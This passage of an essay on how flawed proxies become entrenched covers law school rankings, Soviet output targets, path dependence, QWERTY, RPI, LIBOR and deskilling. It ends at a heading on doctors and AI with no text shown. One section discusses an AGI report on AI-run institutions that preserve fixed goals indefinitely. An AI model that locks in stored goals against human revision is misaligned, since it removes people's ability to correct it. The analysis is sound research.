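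It is less clear how closely applicants still follow the ranks. Above the Law (2024), a legal news site, described a study as evidence that the rankings no longer shape entering classes. Applicants could well have learned to ignore a five-place move in such a volatile list while still preferring a school in the top 14 to one in the forties, so a weak response to yearly changes would not mean that the ranking had lost its influence. In a 2026 survey by the education company Kaplan, 58% of law school admissions officers said the rankings had lost some prestige in the last couple of years, compared with 62% in 2025 and 51% in 2023. These are the views of admissions officers rather than applicants, and many of those officers would like the rankings to have lost prestige.

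Large law firms now make some summer job offers before students have received their first grades, when the firms have little to judge them by except which school admitted them. This gives applicants a new reason to care about the rankings. TaxProf Blog's *Law School Boycotts Made the U.S. News Rankings a Joke* (2025) quotes the argument that a reliable guide to prestige is therefore more useful than before, and that the boycott made the rankings unreliable just as applicants needed them more.

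Applicants have alternatives to US News. The website LSD.Law ranks law schools by which one applicants choose when two admit them, using more than 145,000 such choices (TaxProf Blog's *2026 Law School 'Revealed Preference' Rankings* (2026)). Schools can't improve their rank by changing how they fill in a form. But the ranking isn't independent of US News, because applicants who consulted the US News ranks made many of those choices.

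Although the schools could change the formula by leaving, they had no way to make applicants and employers stop reading the rankings. The deans' letter in the 1990s had asked applicants not to rely on the ranks, but that advice was hard to follow because someone choosing between two unfamiliar schools needs some way to compare them. Each reader also has a reason to use the list that everyone else uses.

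### Whether the schools were avoiding scrutiny

US News gave a much less flattering account of the boycott. In late 2022 the Supreme Court was considering whether to end affirmative action, which it did the following June. Eric Gertler, the executive chairman of US News, said that some deans were already looking to get around such a ruling by putting less weight on test scores and grades (Tipping the Scales' *U.S. News Takes Aim at Top Law Schools Amidst Rankings Boycott*). A school that did this would fall in a ranking that used those numbers, so the school would benefit if the ranking were discredited first.

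There is some evidence of self-interest. Yale's rating among legal academics had slipped shortly before it withdrew, and the Washington Free Beacon's *Before Pulling Out of Rankings, Yale Law School Took a Hit* argued that a further slip could have cost it first place. The Free Beacon is a conservative outlet and had been very critical of Yale, but Yale did later lose first place, under a different formula. Schools that had announced a boycott evidently still wanted to rank well. Muller noticed that they kept sending promotional material to voters in the US News opinion surveys, himself included (Above the Law's *Law School Rankings 'Boycott' Seems Like… Not So Much A Boycott* (2022)).

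Leaving was a poor way to hide, though, because the schools still had to publish their test scores, bar results and employment figures, and US News still ranked them on these. Their complaints about financial aid also match what Espeland and Sauder had heard in interviews years earlier, when nobody was planning a boycott. The brochures are what one would expect from schools that knew they would be ranked anyway. The deans probably believed their criticisms of the rankings and also found it a good moment to make them.

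How law schools spent aid after leaving the rankings would be better evidence than when they left. If the ranking had been pushing them to spend aid on high scorers, they should since have moved some of that money to students who need it. The American Bar Association requires law schools to publish how much they award in scholarships but not how much goes to students from poor families, so outsiders can't easily check.

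## Why Soviet planners could not reform gross-output targets

Unlike Yale, which could stop sending data to US News and go on teaching law, a Soviet factory could not leave the state plan, because the state owned it, supplied its materials and decided who received its products. Soviet leaders knew that gross output, their main industrial target, encouraged waste. They criticised it in national newspapers and spent more than twenty years trying to replace it, but the replacements had many of the same faults. Their experience tests whether understanding a proxy's faults is enough to correct it.

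### How factories met their targets

From the late 1920s Gosplan, the state planning committee, drew up national plans for industry. Ministries divided the targets among factories, mines and other enterprises, whose managers earned bonuses for meeting them. For decades the main target was gross output, the value of everything an enterprise produced, at prices officials had fixed. In *Soviet Planning*, Kushnirsky (1982) draws on almost 14 years at a Gosplan research institute in Ukraine to explain how managers met this target. Gross output included unfinished goods, so managers understated their stocks of unfinished goods when they negotiated the plan and overstated them when they reported results.

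Gross output also included the materials and parts that an enterprise bought from others. Suppose a mine sells ore to a steelworks for 20 roubles, the steelworks sells the steel to a factory for 50, and the factory makes a machine worth 100. The three enterprises together report 170 roubles of output, though the country has only one machine worth 100. If the factory then uses twice as much steel to build an equally useful machine, and officials set prices to cover costs, the ore sells for 40 roubles, the steel for 100 and the machine for 150, so reported output rises to 290.

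This double counting also distorted the national figures. The CIA's *Growth of Industrial Output in Centrally Planned Economies* points out that official growth rates suggested the plans were generally fulfilled, when the physical output of individual products showed that they could not have been.

Officials set some targets by weight, which rewarded factories for making heavy goods. The British economist Alec Nove reported in 1977 that Soviet sheet steel was notoriously thick and heavy for this reason. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories made the heaviest chandeliers they could because their plans were set in tonnes. The most famous example, a factory that met its plan with one gigantic nail, comes from a joke in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*.

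Gross output had some value as a proxy. American estimates put Soviet growth at about 4% a year from 1928 to the early 1980s, though it slowed considerably towards the end. When a country is short of almost everything, more steel of any kind is probably an improvement. The target worked less well once customers needed particular kinds of steel.

### The ratchet effect

Managers also had a reason to produce less than they could. Planners usually based next year's target on this year's result, so a factory that beat its target was likely to get a harder one. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* traces the idea to the American economist Joseph Berliner's 1954 work on Soviet planning.

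Suppose a factory that normally makes 100 tonnes has a target of 100. Its manager gains 100 roubles for every tonne above the target and loses 100 for every tonne below it. Each year planners move the target halfway towards the factory's latest output. The table shows what happens if the factory makes ten extra tonnes in the first year only.

| Year | Target (tonnes) | Output (tonnes) | Manager's gain or loss (roubles) |
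|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | +1,000 |
| 2 | 105 | 100 | −500 |
| 3 | 102.5 | 100 | −250 |
| 4 | 101.25 | 100 | −125 |

Each loss is half the one before, and together they eventually cancel the whole gain. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled a manager who weighs a reward now against harder targets later. In a simple version of such a model, the manager keeps a fraction *r*/(*r* + *λ*) of the reward, where *λ* is the share of any excess that planners add to the next target and *r* is the rate at which the manager discounts future money. With *λ* at 0.5 and *r* at 10% a year, the manager keeps a sixth, or about 167 of the 1,000 roubles. Doubling the bonus rate would also double the later losses, so the fraction would stay the same.

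Soviet practice was harsher than this example. Planners seldom lowered a target, and a manager who missed one could lose the whole bonus. The safest course was therefore to hide spare capacity and beat the target by a little.

### From Liberman's proposals to the 1979 decree

The economist Liberman (1962) described the ratchet in *Liberman Proposal*, an article for the Communist Party newspaper *Pravda*. He wrote that planners worked from the level a factory had already attained, which made life easier for bad enterprises than for good ones. Managers therefore gained more by bargaining for an easy plan than by working well. He proposed that the state tell enterprises only what to make, how much and when to deliver it. Bonuses would depend on profit as a percentage of capital, on a scale that stayed the same for years in each industry. A factory that did well would not face a stricter scale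 the next year, so *λ* would be close to zero.

Three years later, the Soviet premier, Kosygin (1965), told the party's Central Committee in *On Improving Industrial Management* that gross-output targets led factories to make poor goods that nobody wanted. He proposed to judge factories by their sales, total profit and profit relative to capital. He also cut the four labour targets to one, a limit on total wages. But the CIA's *Kosygin's Proposals for Reorganizing Soviet Economic Management* noted that he offered "no revolutionary plan". In the same speech, he restored the central industrial ministries, which Khrushchev had replaced with regional councils.

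The Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko warned in 1967 that early results looked good partly because the government had moved the most efficient enterprises to the new system first. His article is available from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History as *Problems of Raising Efficiency*.

Managers soon learned to meet a sales target by selling fewer goods for more money. Kushnirsky describes how they favoured products containing costly materials and parts from other enterprises, much as they had under gross output. Rising prices also made rouble targets easier to beat, because planners assumed smaller increases than occurred, hoping to discourage them. The average price of a truck, for example, rose by 43.7% between 1975 and 1980. Power producers pressed customers to take more electricity at the end of the year. Planners abolished the sales target for electricity and gas only in 1974–75, after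 the world energy crisis.

Planners then brought back many of the old controls. They had cut the number of products with centrally planned quantities from about 4,000 in 1963–64 to about 2,700 by the end of the 1960s, but the number was back to almost 4,000 in 1981. In 1973 they restored compulsory targets for labour productivity, and in 1976 they added one for the share of high-quality products.

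Planners also tried to stop factories from making up for a missed delivery by sending extra goods to another customer. Suppose a factory plans to sell goods worth 100 roubles. It sends one customer 20 roubles' worth too much and another 10 roubles' worth too little, so its sales are 110. Under a method planners developed in 1976–77, only 90 would count towards the bonus. This sensible repair cut bonuses by 128 million roubles in 1979, but it had little effect on deliveries because plans and delivery terms changed so often that planners struggled to tell which factories were at fault.

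Another repair, introduced in 1973, could have weakened the ratchet. Kushnirsky gives a formula from Berliner for the bonus fund in an enterprise's annual plan, which in slightly different symbols is:

*B* = *B*₀ + *W*[*k*₁(*V* − *V*₀) + *k*₂(*P* − *P*₀) + *k*₃(*L* − *L*₀)]

*B*₀ is the fund the five-year plan promised for that year, and *W* is the wage bill before the plan began. *V*, *P* and *L* are the annual targets for growth in output, the profit rate and growth in labour productivity, and *V*₀, *P*₀ and *L*₀ are the corresponding figures in the five-year plan. Planners chose the three constants *k*. A manager who revealed spare capacity by accepting higher annual targets would get a larger fund. But the manager had to trust planners not to use that information later. Bonus rates for the same achievement varied a great deal over the years.

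In a July 1979 decree, the government turned to normative net output, which dealt directly with double counting. Officials would assign each product a fixed value covering labour and profit but not materials. In the earlier example, the factory would get credit for 50 roubles regardless of how much steel it used. But officials now had to set values for a huge number of products, and managers could gain by choosing the ones with generous values. Hewett (1984), in *Soviet Central Planning*, calls the decree "virtually stillborn".

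Hewett quotes the American economist Gertrude Schroeder, who called this history a "treadmill of reforms", and Berliner, who wrote that reform had become routine, with a new package every five or six years. Holzman (1982) predicted that the 1979 reform would not be the last, and by 1984 the government was testing the next one in five ministries.

### Why the substitutes failed

Prices were one obstacle to reform. Hewett explains that officials based them on production costs and ignored demand, so a large profit did not mean that a factory was making something people valued. In the clothing industry, the best enterprises were about four times as profitable as the worst, and sales growth depended on the quality and price of the cloth an enterprise received rather than on how well it worked. Coal mines had so little chance of increasing sales that officials invented special prices to guarantee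 them a minimum bonus. Planners could not safely let managers follow such prices, so they kept fixing quantities, which in turn left little need for prices to reflect demand.

The ministries were another obstacle to reform. They had to deliver the quantities in the national plan, whatever the official rules for enterprises were. A ministry that owed the state a million tonnes of steel had little reason to want its factories to make lighter sheets. A CIA paper of December 1977, which Noren reprints in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance*, reports that ministries added many targets of their own after the 1965 reform had removed some. They also controlled rewards and penalties. The paper predicted that state and party officials would oppose any real move to markets, since it would threaten their jobs and their control over resources. Checks on the figures were weak too. In 1989 a Soviet statistical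 official admitted that checks for false reporting concentrated on individual enterprises and eased off as the target became more important.

The sales target was supposed to make factories satisfy their customers, but customers had no leverage because they had no other supplier. Kushnirsky says that buyers accepted whatever terms suited the supplier. A buyer who complained might get its materials late and miss its own plan. The state arbitration committee heard thousands of complaints about broken contracts every year, and the injured party was always the buyer.

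The freedom to leave may also limit the ratchet effect. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, ran experiments in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. Workers held back output substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, but the effect nearly disappeared once firms or workers had to compete. Soviet workers could change jobs, but a factory could not switch to a different planner.

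Critics could attack an indicator but not the system that needed one. Kushnirsky describes a cycle in which specialists wrote memos about an indicator's faults, economists then published articles, and a few years later planners might replace it with another that had its own faults. He thought some probably wanted to change the principle but could not propose it. Researchers could lose their jobs if Gosplan rejected their results. Hewett notes that after the debates of the 1960s even the word "reform" went out of use, and officials spoke of "perfecting" the system. Time's *Pitfalls In the Planning* argues that economic reforms always ran into trouble because they led to forbidden political reforms.

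These obstacles reinforced one another, so Soviet history alone cannot show how much each contributed. Hewett concludes that partial reforms should be expected to fail. If planners changed a factory's bonuses but not its ministry's targets, the ministry would undo the change. Hungary's communist government abolished compulsory output targets for firms in 1968, but the Hungarian economist János Kornai found that managers bargained with officials over subsidies, taxes and credit instead. One-party rule alone therefore did not prevent a government from dropping the targets, but dropping them did not free firms from the officials above them.

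### Whether knowledge was enough

By 1965 at the latest, both officials and readers of *Pravda* understood what was wrong with gross-output targets. This is strong evidence that a society can recognise a bad proxy, discuss it in public and still fail to correct it. It makes Davidson's imagined society, which ignores good studies of its own decline, less far-fetched.

But few Soviet professionals saw how the economy's problems depended on each other, according to Kushnirsky, who thought most planners competent. They tended to blame bad leaders, and as far as he knew, even those who wanted political change had no economic programme. People knew that the thick steel was wasteful, but far fewer could have designed a working alternative.

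Some people who understood the problem did have power. Kosygin was premier, and Hewett believes that he and other leaders sincerely wanted their reforms to work. They had formal authority over every factory but much less effective control, because they had to act through ministries that had reasons to keep the old targets. Soviet citizens might have pressed for reform, but they had no free elections in which to punish failure. Hewett points out that they were also divided, because people who wanted better goods feared what reform would do to their jobs.

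Soviet leaders also had a reason to wait. The CIA paper Noren reprints predicted that they would tolerate familiar faults as long as the economy still grew a little, and would consider radical reform only in a severe crisis. Factories kept making steel that was too heavy but usable, so their targets did not become impossible to defend, unlike the later 100% target in No Child Left Behind.

### How the regime ended

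Planners did correct some problems. They stopped rewarding power producers for selling more electricity, and their new method for missed deliveries was better than the old one. But these fixes were narrow and slow, and managers usually found another way to meet their targets with little benefit to customers.

A more serious objection is that the target regime ended. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in 1985, allowed much freer criticism and loosened central control, and the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. The regime was therefore not permanent by the definition used here. But it had lasted about sixty years, so a worker who started at 20 under the first five-year plan would have reached 80 before it ended.

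Abandoning planned targets also caused great hardship. *The Soviet Economic Crisis*, a 1991 memorandum from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, describes empty shelves in state shops and hoarding by citizens and enterprises while the old system was still in place. Russia's measured output then fell by about 40% between 1990 and 1998, and male life expectancy fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994. The output figure probably overstates the loss, since some of the lost output was goods that nobody would have chosen to buy. The break-up of the country, the government's later policies and heavy drinking also contributed to the suffering, so only part of it resulted from abandoning planned targets.

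Other countries left central planning with less economic damage. Poland's economy shrank sharply after 1989 but had passed its earlier level by 1996. In the 1980s China let state factories sell whatever they made beyond the plan at market prices, and its economy kept growing. The policy gave managers a reason to use spare capacity and gave some customers a choice of supplier. It also let officials watch market prices form before they gave up the plan. China was much poorer and more rural than the Soviet Union, and a smaller share of its people worked in state industry, so the same approach might not have worked for the Soviets.

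## How a proxy becomes too costly to replace

Soviet prices, bonuses and ministries had developed around output targets, so planners could not replace a target without disturbing everything else. Something similar can happen without a central plan. People train for a measure, write contracts around it and build software to record it, which gives others a reason to adopt it. These increasing returns are one cause of path dependence, in which an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones.

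### Arthur's model

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (W. Brian Arthur, 1989) gives the standard model of this process. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone gets more from a technology if more people have already chosen it. Each person chooses the technology that is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it.

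The model applies equally well to schools choosing between two exams. Suppose *m* schools already use exam A and *n* use exam B. A type R school gets 10 + 2*m* from A and 5 + 2*n* from B. A type S school gets 5 + 2*m* from A and 10 + 2*n* from B. The table shows one possible order of arrival.

| Arrival | Type | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
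| 1 | R | 10 | 5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | S | 7 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | R | 12 | 7 | A | 1 |
| 4 | R | 14 | 7 | A | 2 |
| 5 | S | 11 | 12 | B | 1 |
| 6 | R | 16 | 9 | A | 2 |
| 7 | R | 18 | 9 | A | 3 |
| 8 | S | 15 | 14 | A | 4 |

The eighth school prefers B but chooses A, because A's lead of three is worth 6 and the school's own preference is worth only 5. Every later school will also choose A, and each one adds to A's lead.

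Neither exam is better here, and B would have won if more type S schools had happened to arrive early. If both types are equally likely to arrive next, A's chance of winning is one half at the start, two-thirds after it gets the first school, and five-sixths once it leads by two. The contest lasts nine arrivals on average.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, used an earlier version of the model to show that delay makes intervention more expensive. A government that wanted exam B could pay each of the first three schools 6 to choose it, and B would then win without further help. If the government waited until A led by 20, it would have to offer the next school more than 35 if it was type S, or more than 45 if it was type R. It would then have to keep paying, though less each time, until B had nearly caught up.

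Not every kind of increasing return causes lock-in. If the benefit of sharing an exam with other schools stopped growing once the exam had two users, a type S school could never get more than 9 from A and would always get at least 10 from B, so both exams would survive. Arthur's model also leaves out most ways of escaping lock-in, because its adopters cannot wait, change their minds or make a deal with one another.

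### Where increasing returns come from

Arthur identified four sources of increasing returns for technologies. Paul Pierson extended them to institutions in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). All four can apply to a measure such as a school test.

| Source | How it favours an existing test |
|---|---|
| Large fixed costs | The state has already paid to write the test and build a database, so testing one more pupil is cheap |
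| Learning | Teachers and officials know what the scores mean and how to use them |
| Coordination | Universities can compare applicants only if their schools use the same test |
| Expectations | Publishers write textbooks for the test they expect to last |

In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (1994), the economic historian Paul David compares an organisation's information channels and codes to its long-lasting equipment. Like a factory's machines, they are expensive to set up and hard to use for anything else. Unlike most machines, a measure also builds up a record. Officials can see a trend in thirty years of scores on one test, while a new test, however good, starts with no history. The old test therefore becomes more valuable each year it stays in use, even if no new school adopts it.

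### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the Milwaukee printer Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its metal arms from jamming. Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and finished the layout, putting all the letters of "type writer" in the top row so that salesmen could type the name quickly. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 of these machines. Rival machines that could not jam soon appeared, some with more sensible layouts.

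David thinks QWERTY became the standard because of touch typing, which people developed in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. Firms then wanted machines that typists already knew, which gave more typists a reason to learn the same layout. Typists could not easily retrain, so manufacturers, who could change their keyboards cheaply, switched to the layout typists knew. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, although the layout's original purpose was disappearing.

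David also concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". In 1932 August Dvorak and a colleague patented a layout meant to be faster, and David reports US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who switched to it repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. The Library of Congress (2023) puts the reported gain in production at about 74%. But Dvorak was the Navy's efficiency expert at the time, so he was not a neutral judge. The federal government announced its own trial in 1956 and decided a few months later to stay with QWERTY.

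Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. The ten-day figure is also hard to believe, since any large employer could have made money by retraining its typists. David answers that firms had little reason to teach a skill that typists could take to another employer. That would explain why a firm refused to pay for a year of training, but not why it refused training that recovered its cost in ten days, since few typists leave within a fortnight.

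Laboratory evidence also favours the critics. In 2009 Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested whether people would stay with an inferior product and found no case in which they did. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes their conclusion that the danger "lies more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. However, people in an experiment have no careers or contracts that depend on the old product. QWERTY is good evidence that a standard can outlast the reason for it, but not that the standard was a bad one.

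### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three claims that people often run together:

- **First degree:** an early choice persists but does no harm. A country that happened to start driving on the left is no worse off for it.
- **Second degree:** the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known. A ministry adopts a test, and ten years later teachers find a way to coach pupils for it.
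- **Third degree:** people know of a better option and could reach it at a cost worth paying, but they don't. This includes cases where they could have done so in the past and it is now too late.

Only the third counts as a failure that somebody should have corrected. Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare in markets, and explain why with an example from Arthur. Technology A gives its first user a payoff of 10 and technology B gives its first user 4, but B's payoff rises faster and overtakes A's after thirty adoptions. Short-sighted users would all choose A. But if someone owned B, perhaps through a patent, they could pay early users to choose it and recover the money from later ones. With 100 expected users, B's owner could afford up to 2,090 in such payments, and A's owner only 1,450.

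A product with an early lead can still lose. Sony's Betamax video recorder had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS machines, which could record for longer, began outselling it within months of their launch in 1977.

This defence works much less well for public measures. Nobody owns a better way to measure crime or poverty, so nobody can profit by paying governments to adopt it early. Pierson makes the same objection about institutions, since no investor can patent a good legal system. He also thinks second-degree cases matter more than Liebowitz and Margolis allow, because we can't explain why a society took a particular direction without understanding its honest mistakes too.

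In the third degree, a mistake can also stop being worth correcting if the correction is delayed long enough. Suppose a bad measure does £10 million of harm a year. At an interest rate of 5%, avoiding that harm for ever is worth £200 million. Replacing the measure would cost £50 million today, but contracts and software built around it add £20 million to the cost each year. After about seven and a half years, replacement costs more than it saves, and an official would be right to keep the measure.

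The result depends on how fast the harm grows. If the harm also rose by £1 million each year, the benefit of avoiding future harm would always exceed the cost of replacement. This is the optimists' argument that people's motive for repair grows with the damage. But the calculation depends on people being able to see the harm, and on those who would pay for the change caring about those who suffer without it.

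### Why politics may be harder to reverse

Pierson expects increasing returns to be especially common in politics, for four reasons:

- Political action is mostly collective. A campaign against a measure succeeds only if enough people join, so each of them has a reason to wait for others.
- Laws and formal rules are everywhere, and people organise their lives around them. Once a law refers to a measure, other laws and budgets begin to rely on it.
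- People who hold authority can use it to gain more. Officials who look good on a measure can write rules that protect it.
- Politics is complicated and its results are hard to judge. A firm that chooses badly loses money, but a ministry may never learn that another measure would have worked better.

He gives three further reasons why the results are hard to reverse. Competition and learning are weaker in politics than in markets, politicians plan for shorter periods than investors do, and many institutions are deliberately designed to make change difficult. A minister who replaces a national test faces the costs and complaints immediately, while the benefits may come under a successor from another party. No Child Left Behind stayed in force for eight years after it was due for renewal in 2007 because Congress could not agree on a replacement.

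Unlike markets, governments can make everyone switch at once. Arthur illustrates lock-in with an island where drivers settle on one side of the road, after which small rewards for changing sides would be useless. Sweden was in this position in 1955, when about 83% of voters in a referendum chose to keep driving on the left. The government ordered the change anyway, and the whole country switched to the right on 3 September 1967.

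Private organisations can sometimes also coordinate. As *Path Dependence* explains, a track gauge is more useful to a railway when more of its connecting lines use the same one. No railway therefore wants to convert alone, but in 1886 the railways of the American South converted more than 11,000 miles of track together over about two days.

### Two financial measures

Britain's Retail Prices Index (RPI) shows how contracts can keep a measure in use after its producers have stopped endorsing it. The RPI usually rises faster than the newer index that the national statistics office prefers. In 2013 the office concluded that one of the RPI's formulas did not meet international standards, and the index lost its status as a National Statistic. By then rail fares, student loans, many pensions and a large share of government bonds were linked to it. Some of the bonds had a clause protecting investors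 from harmful changes to the index.

In 2020 the government and the statistics authority announced that the RPI would adopt the newer index's methods from February 2030, when the change can no longer affect payments on the last bonds with that clause. The correction will come seventeen years after the statisticians identified the fault. If the RPI rises by 3% a year and a better index by 2%, a payment linked to the RPI will be about 18% higher after seventeen years than one linked to the better index. Rail passengers and taxpayers pay for the error, but investors and pensioners gain from it and so have good reason to resist a correction.

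LIBOR was even more deeply entrenched. It was an average of the interest rates at which large banks said they could borrow from one another, and it determined payments on contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. From 2012, regulators fined several banks whose employees had submitted false rates to help their own traders. In 2017, a British regulator announced that it would stop making banks submit rates after 2021.

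Regulators and banks then moved contracts to rates calculated from actual loans. Some old contracts did not specify a usable replacement, and in 2022 the US Congress passed a law that supplied one. The last LIBOR rates ended in September 2024, twelve years after the first large fine.

The LIBOR case is strong evidence against the idea that a gamed measure can become too embedded to remove. But the regulators could prove the manipulation, had power over the banks, and had better numbers from the lending market, advantages that many reformers lack. Removing LIBOR still took them twelve years, and a measure that drifted faster could have done great damage in that time.

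### The cost of replacing AI systems

There is less evidence about AI, and it is newer. The Republican chairs of two US House committees have published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. As The Record described it, companies including Airbnb and DoorDash had adopted the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. That estimate is a prediction, and the chairs have an interest in making delay sound dangerous because they want to bar the models from federal contract work.

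Two attempts to withdraw AI systems give a little more evidence. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the older models in ChatGPT with GPT-5, and so many users complained about losing GPT-4o that the company restored it for paying customers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The attachment of the users who complained had delayed the withdrawal by about six months.

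Also in February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and gave departments that already relied on them, such as Defense, six months to do so. Anthropic challenged the government in court, so the order doesn't reliably show how long removal takes. But the six-month allowance suggests officials thought a large user could change suppliers in months rather than decades.

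In both cases the users could move to another capable model, but giving up AI altogether would be much harder. If an organisation has dismissed the people who used to do the work, the loss of their skills makes it harder still.

Changing the AI supplier also does not correct a proxy. A company that replaces its model but tells the new one to maximise the same sales figure has paid to switch without changing the target. It could instead keep the model and change the target, as YouTube did when it stopped recommending videos purely for clicks. Dependence on AI makes a proxy permanent only if the model and the proxy become hard to separate, for example because the company trained its model on years of data about the old target and has no data about anything else.

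AI may also make an old measure easier to replace, since it can rewrite software that relies on the measure, convert records and find every contract that mentions it. It still cannot measure something that nobody recorded at the time or take away a bondholder's legal rights.

### Could an institution's goals stay fixed for ever?

All the entrenched standards above lasted decades, or a century and a half in the case of QWERTY. In their 2022 report *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a human can, would enable an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

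The argument begins with three reasons institutions change today: leaders die and their successors want different things, staff forget or reinterpret the founders' instructions, and rivals or rebels overthrow the institution. AI could remove the first two causes. An institution run by AI would never have to lose its leaders, and it could store its goals digitally in many places.

Digital storage matters because computers can correct copying errors almost perfectly. Suppose each copy of a digit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year. A single copy would have about a 63% chance of flipping at least once over a million years. If a machine keeps three independent copies and every year corrects any that disagrees with the other two, an error survives only when at least two flip in the same year. The chance of that is about three in a trillion per year, or three in a million over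 a million years. More copies reduce the chance further.

A perfectly preserved text can still change its meaning, as arguments over old constitutions show. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest preserving minds as well. The institution could store the AI systems that first understood its goals, or detailed computer emulations of its founders' brains. When something unforeseen came up, it could restart an original copy and consult it. This would help only if the copy received an honest account of the new situation, but several copies could check one another's information.

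The remaining threat to such an institution comes from outside. The report claims that the institution could last if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. This claim is about what is technically possible, not how likely it is to happen. It also assumes that people can build AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it, whereas Christiano's slow drift begins with a failure to do that and has no founders who decide to lock in a particular future.

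The error correction described in the report would protect whatever goal an institution has stored, even one that wasn't worth storing. If the stored goal were "keep reported crime low", the institution would preserve that wording perfectly while the police found new ways to satisfy it without reducing crime. Exact preservation would also have kept the Soviet gross-output target in place after the shortages that once justified it had eased. But the technology could equally well preserve people's ability to make corrections. An institution that stored the underlying goal and a procedure for revising its measures might resist drift better than any human institution.

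The economist Robin Hanson disputed part of this picture in a 2022 commentary on William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which draws on the report. Hanson thinks immortality would not be enough to keep a ruler's values stable. He also points out that values could become fixed without any ruler, because those that spread best would crowd out the rest. He worries that a central authority strong enough to prevent this would itself be a likely source of lock-in.

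Hanson's second route is closer to slow drift. If organisations that pursued crude proxies kept outgrowing those that did not, the proxies could become permanent without anyone deciding to store them. Competition would have to keep favouring the same proxies as circumstances changed, which is much less certain than copying a file.

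## Whether people could still recognise a failing proxy

Regulators replaced LIBOR because they could prove that banks had submitted false rates. People have no reason to replace a measure, however easy that would be, if they can't tell that it has failed. Clarke's argument for lock-in relies heavily on deskilling, which means people losing an ability through disuse or lack of training.

Doing a task and judging whether someone has done it well are separate skills. A diner who can't cook can still tell that the soup is too salty. Judging takes more expertise when the result is hidden or takes years to appear. A patient cannot tell whether a doctor overlooked a small growth in the bowel, and a second doctor can find out only by repeating the examination, which takes the same skill. Institutions use proxies mostly where results are hard to see, so the people judging that work are especially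 likely to need experience of doing it.

### Nuclear weapons and tacit knowledge

Some of what experts know is hard to write down. Sociologists call this tacit knowledge, and people acquire it through practice or by working alongside someone who has it. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, compare it to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few could explain. Their *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) argues that bomb design depends on it. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, later generations would partly have to reinvent the bomb, even if every physics textbook survived.

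Many of the physicists who planned the laboratory at Los Alamos expected the design to be easy once they had the plutonium or uranium. MacKenzie writes in *Knowing Machines* that the first plan provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff.

In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet scientists set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. They also had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so missing know-how explains only part of the delay. But Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

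By the 1980s American nuclear weapon designers had programs of up to a million lines to predict how a design would behave. They told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they still needed human judgement, and one said a program sometimes gave the right answer without anyone knowing why. They trusted a new program only after it had reproduced the results of past test explosions. In 1995 the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, and their number was falling.

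### Making Fogbank again

The United States soon struggled to recover a much smaller piece of this knowledge. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the warheads of some submarine-launched missiles. The government made it in the 1980s and later closed the factory, partly because the material is extremely hazardous, as Godsberg explains in *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank*. The government later needed more Fogbank to refurbish the warheads, but engineers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, tried for several years to make it and failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*.

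A government auditor, quoted by Fox News, concluded in 2009 that the nuclear agency "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". The agency had kept few records, and almost all the staff who knew the process had left. The agency denied this in answers reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, saying that it had never lost the recipe and had needed to recreate its production capacity.

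Both accounts could be partly right, because a recipe can survive and still leave out something essential. According to the popular website Historic Mysteries, modern cleaning methods were removing an impurity that Fogbank needed. The original makers had apparently not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down. Once engineers understood its role, they could control the quality better than the original makers had. Production began in 2008, after about ten years of work.

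Some people cited the episode as a reason to design new warheads. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that the loss was less serious than they suggested, because the agency recovered the process once it gave the work some priority.

Fogbank is encouraging evidence that lost skills can be relearned, but the engineers had lost only the ability to make the material. They could still judge it, so they could tell that their early batches were wrong and recognise when they had succeeded. A school system that had forgotten how to teach well might have no equivalent test of its teaching.

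### Doctors who became used to AI

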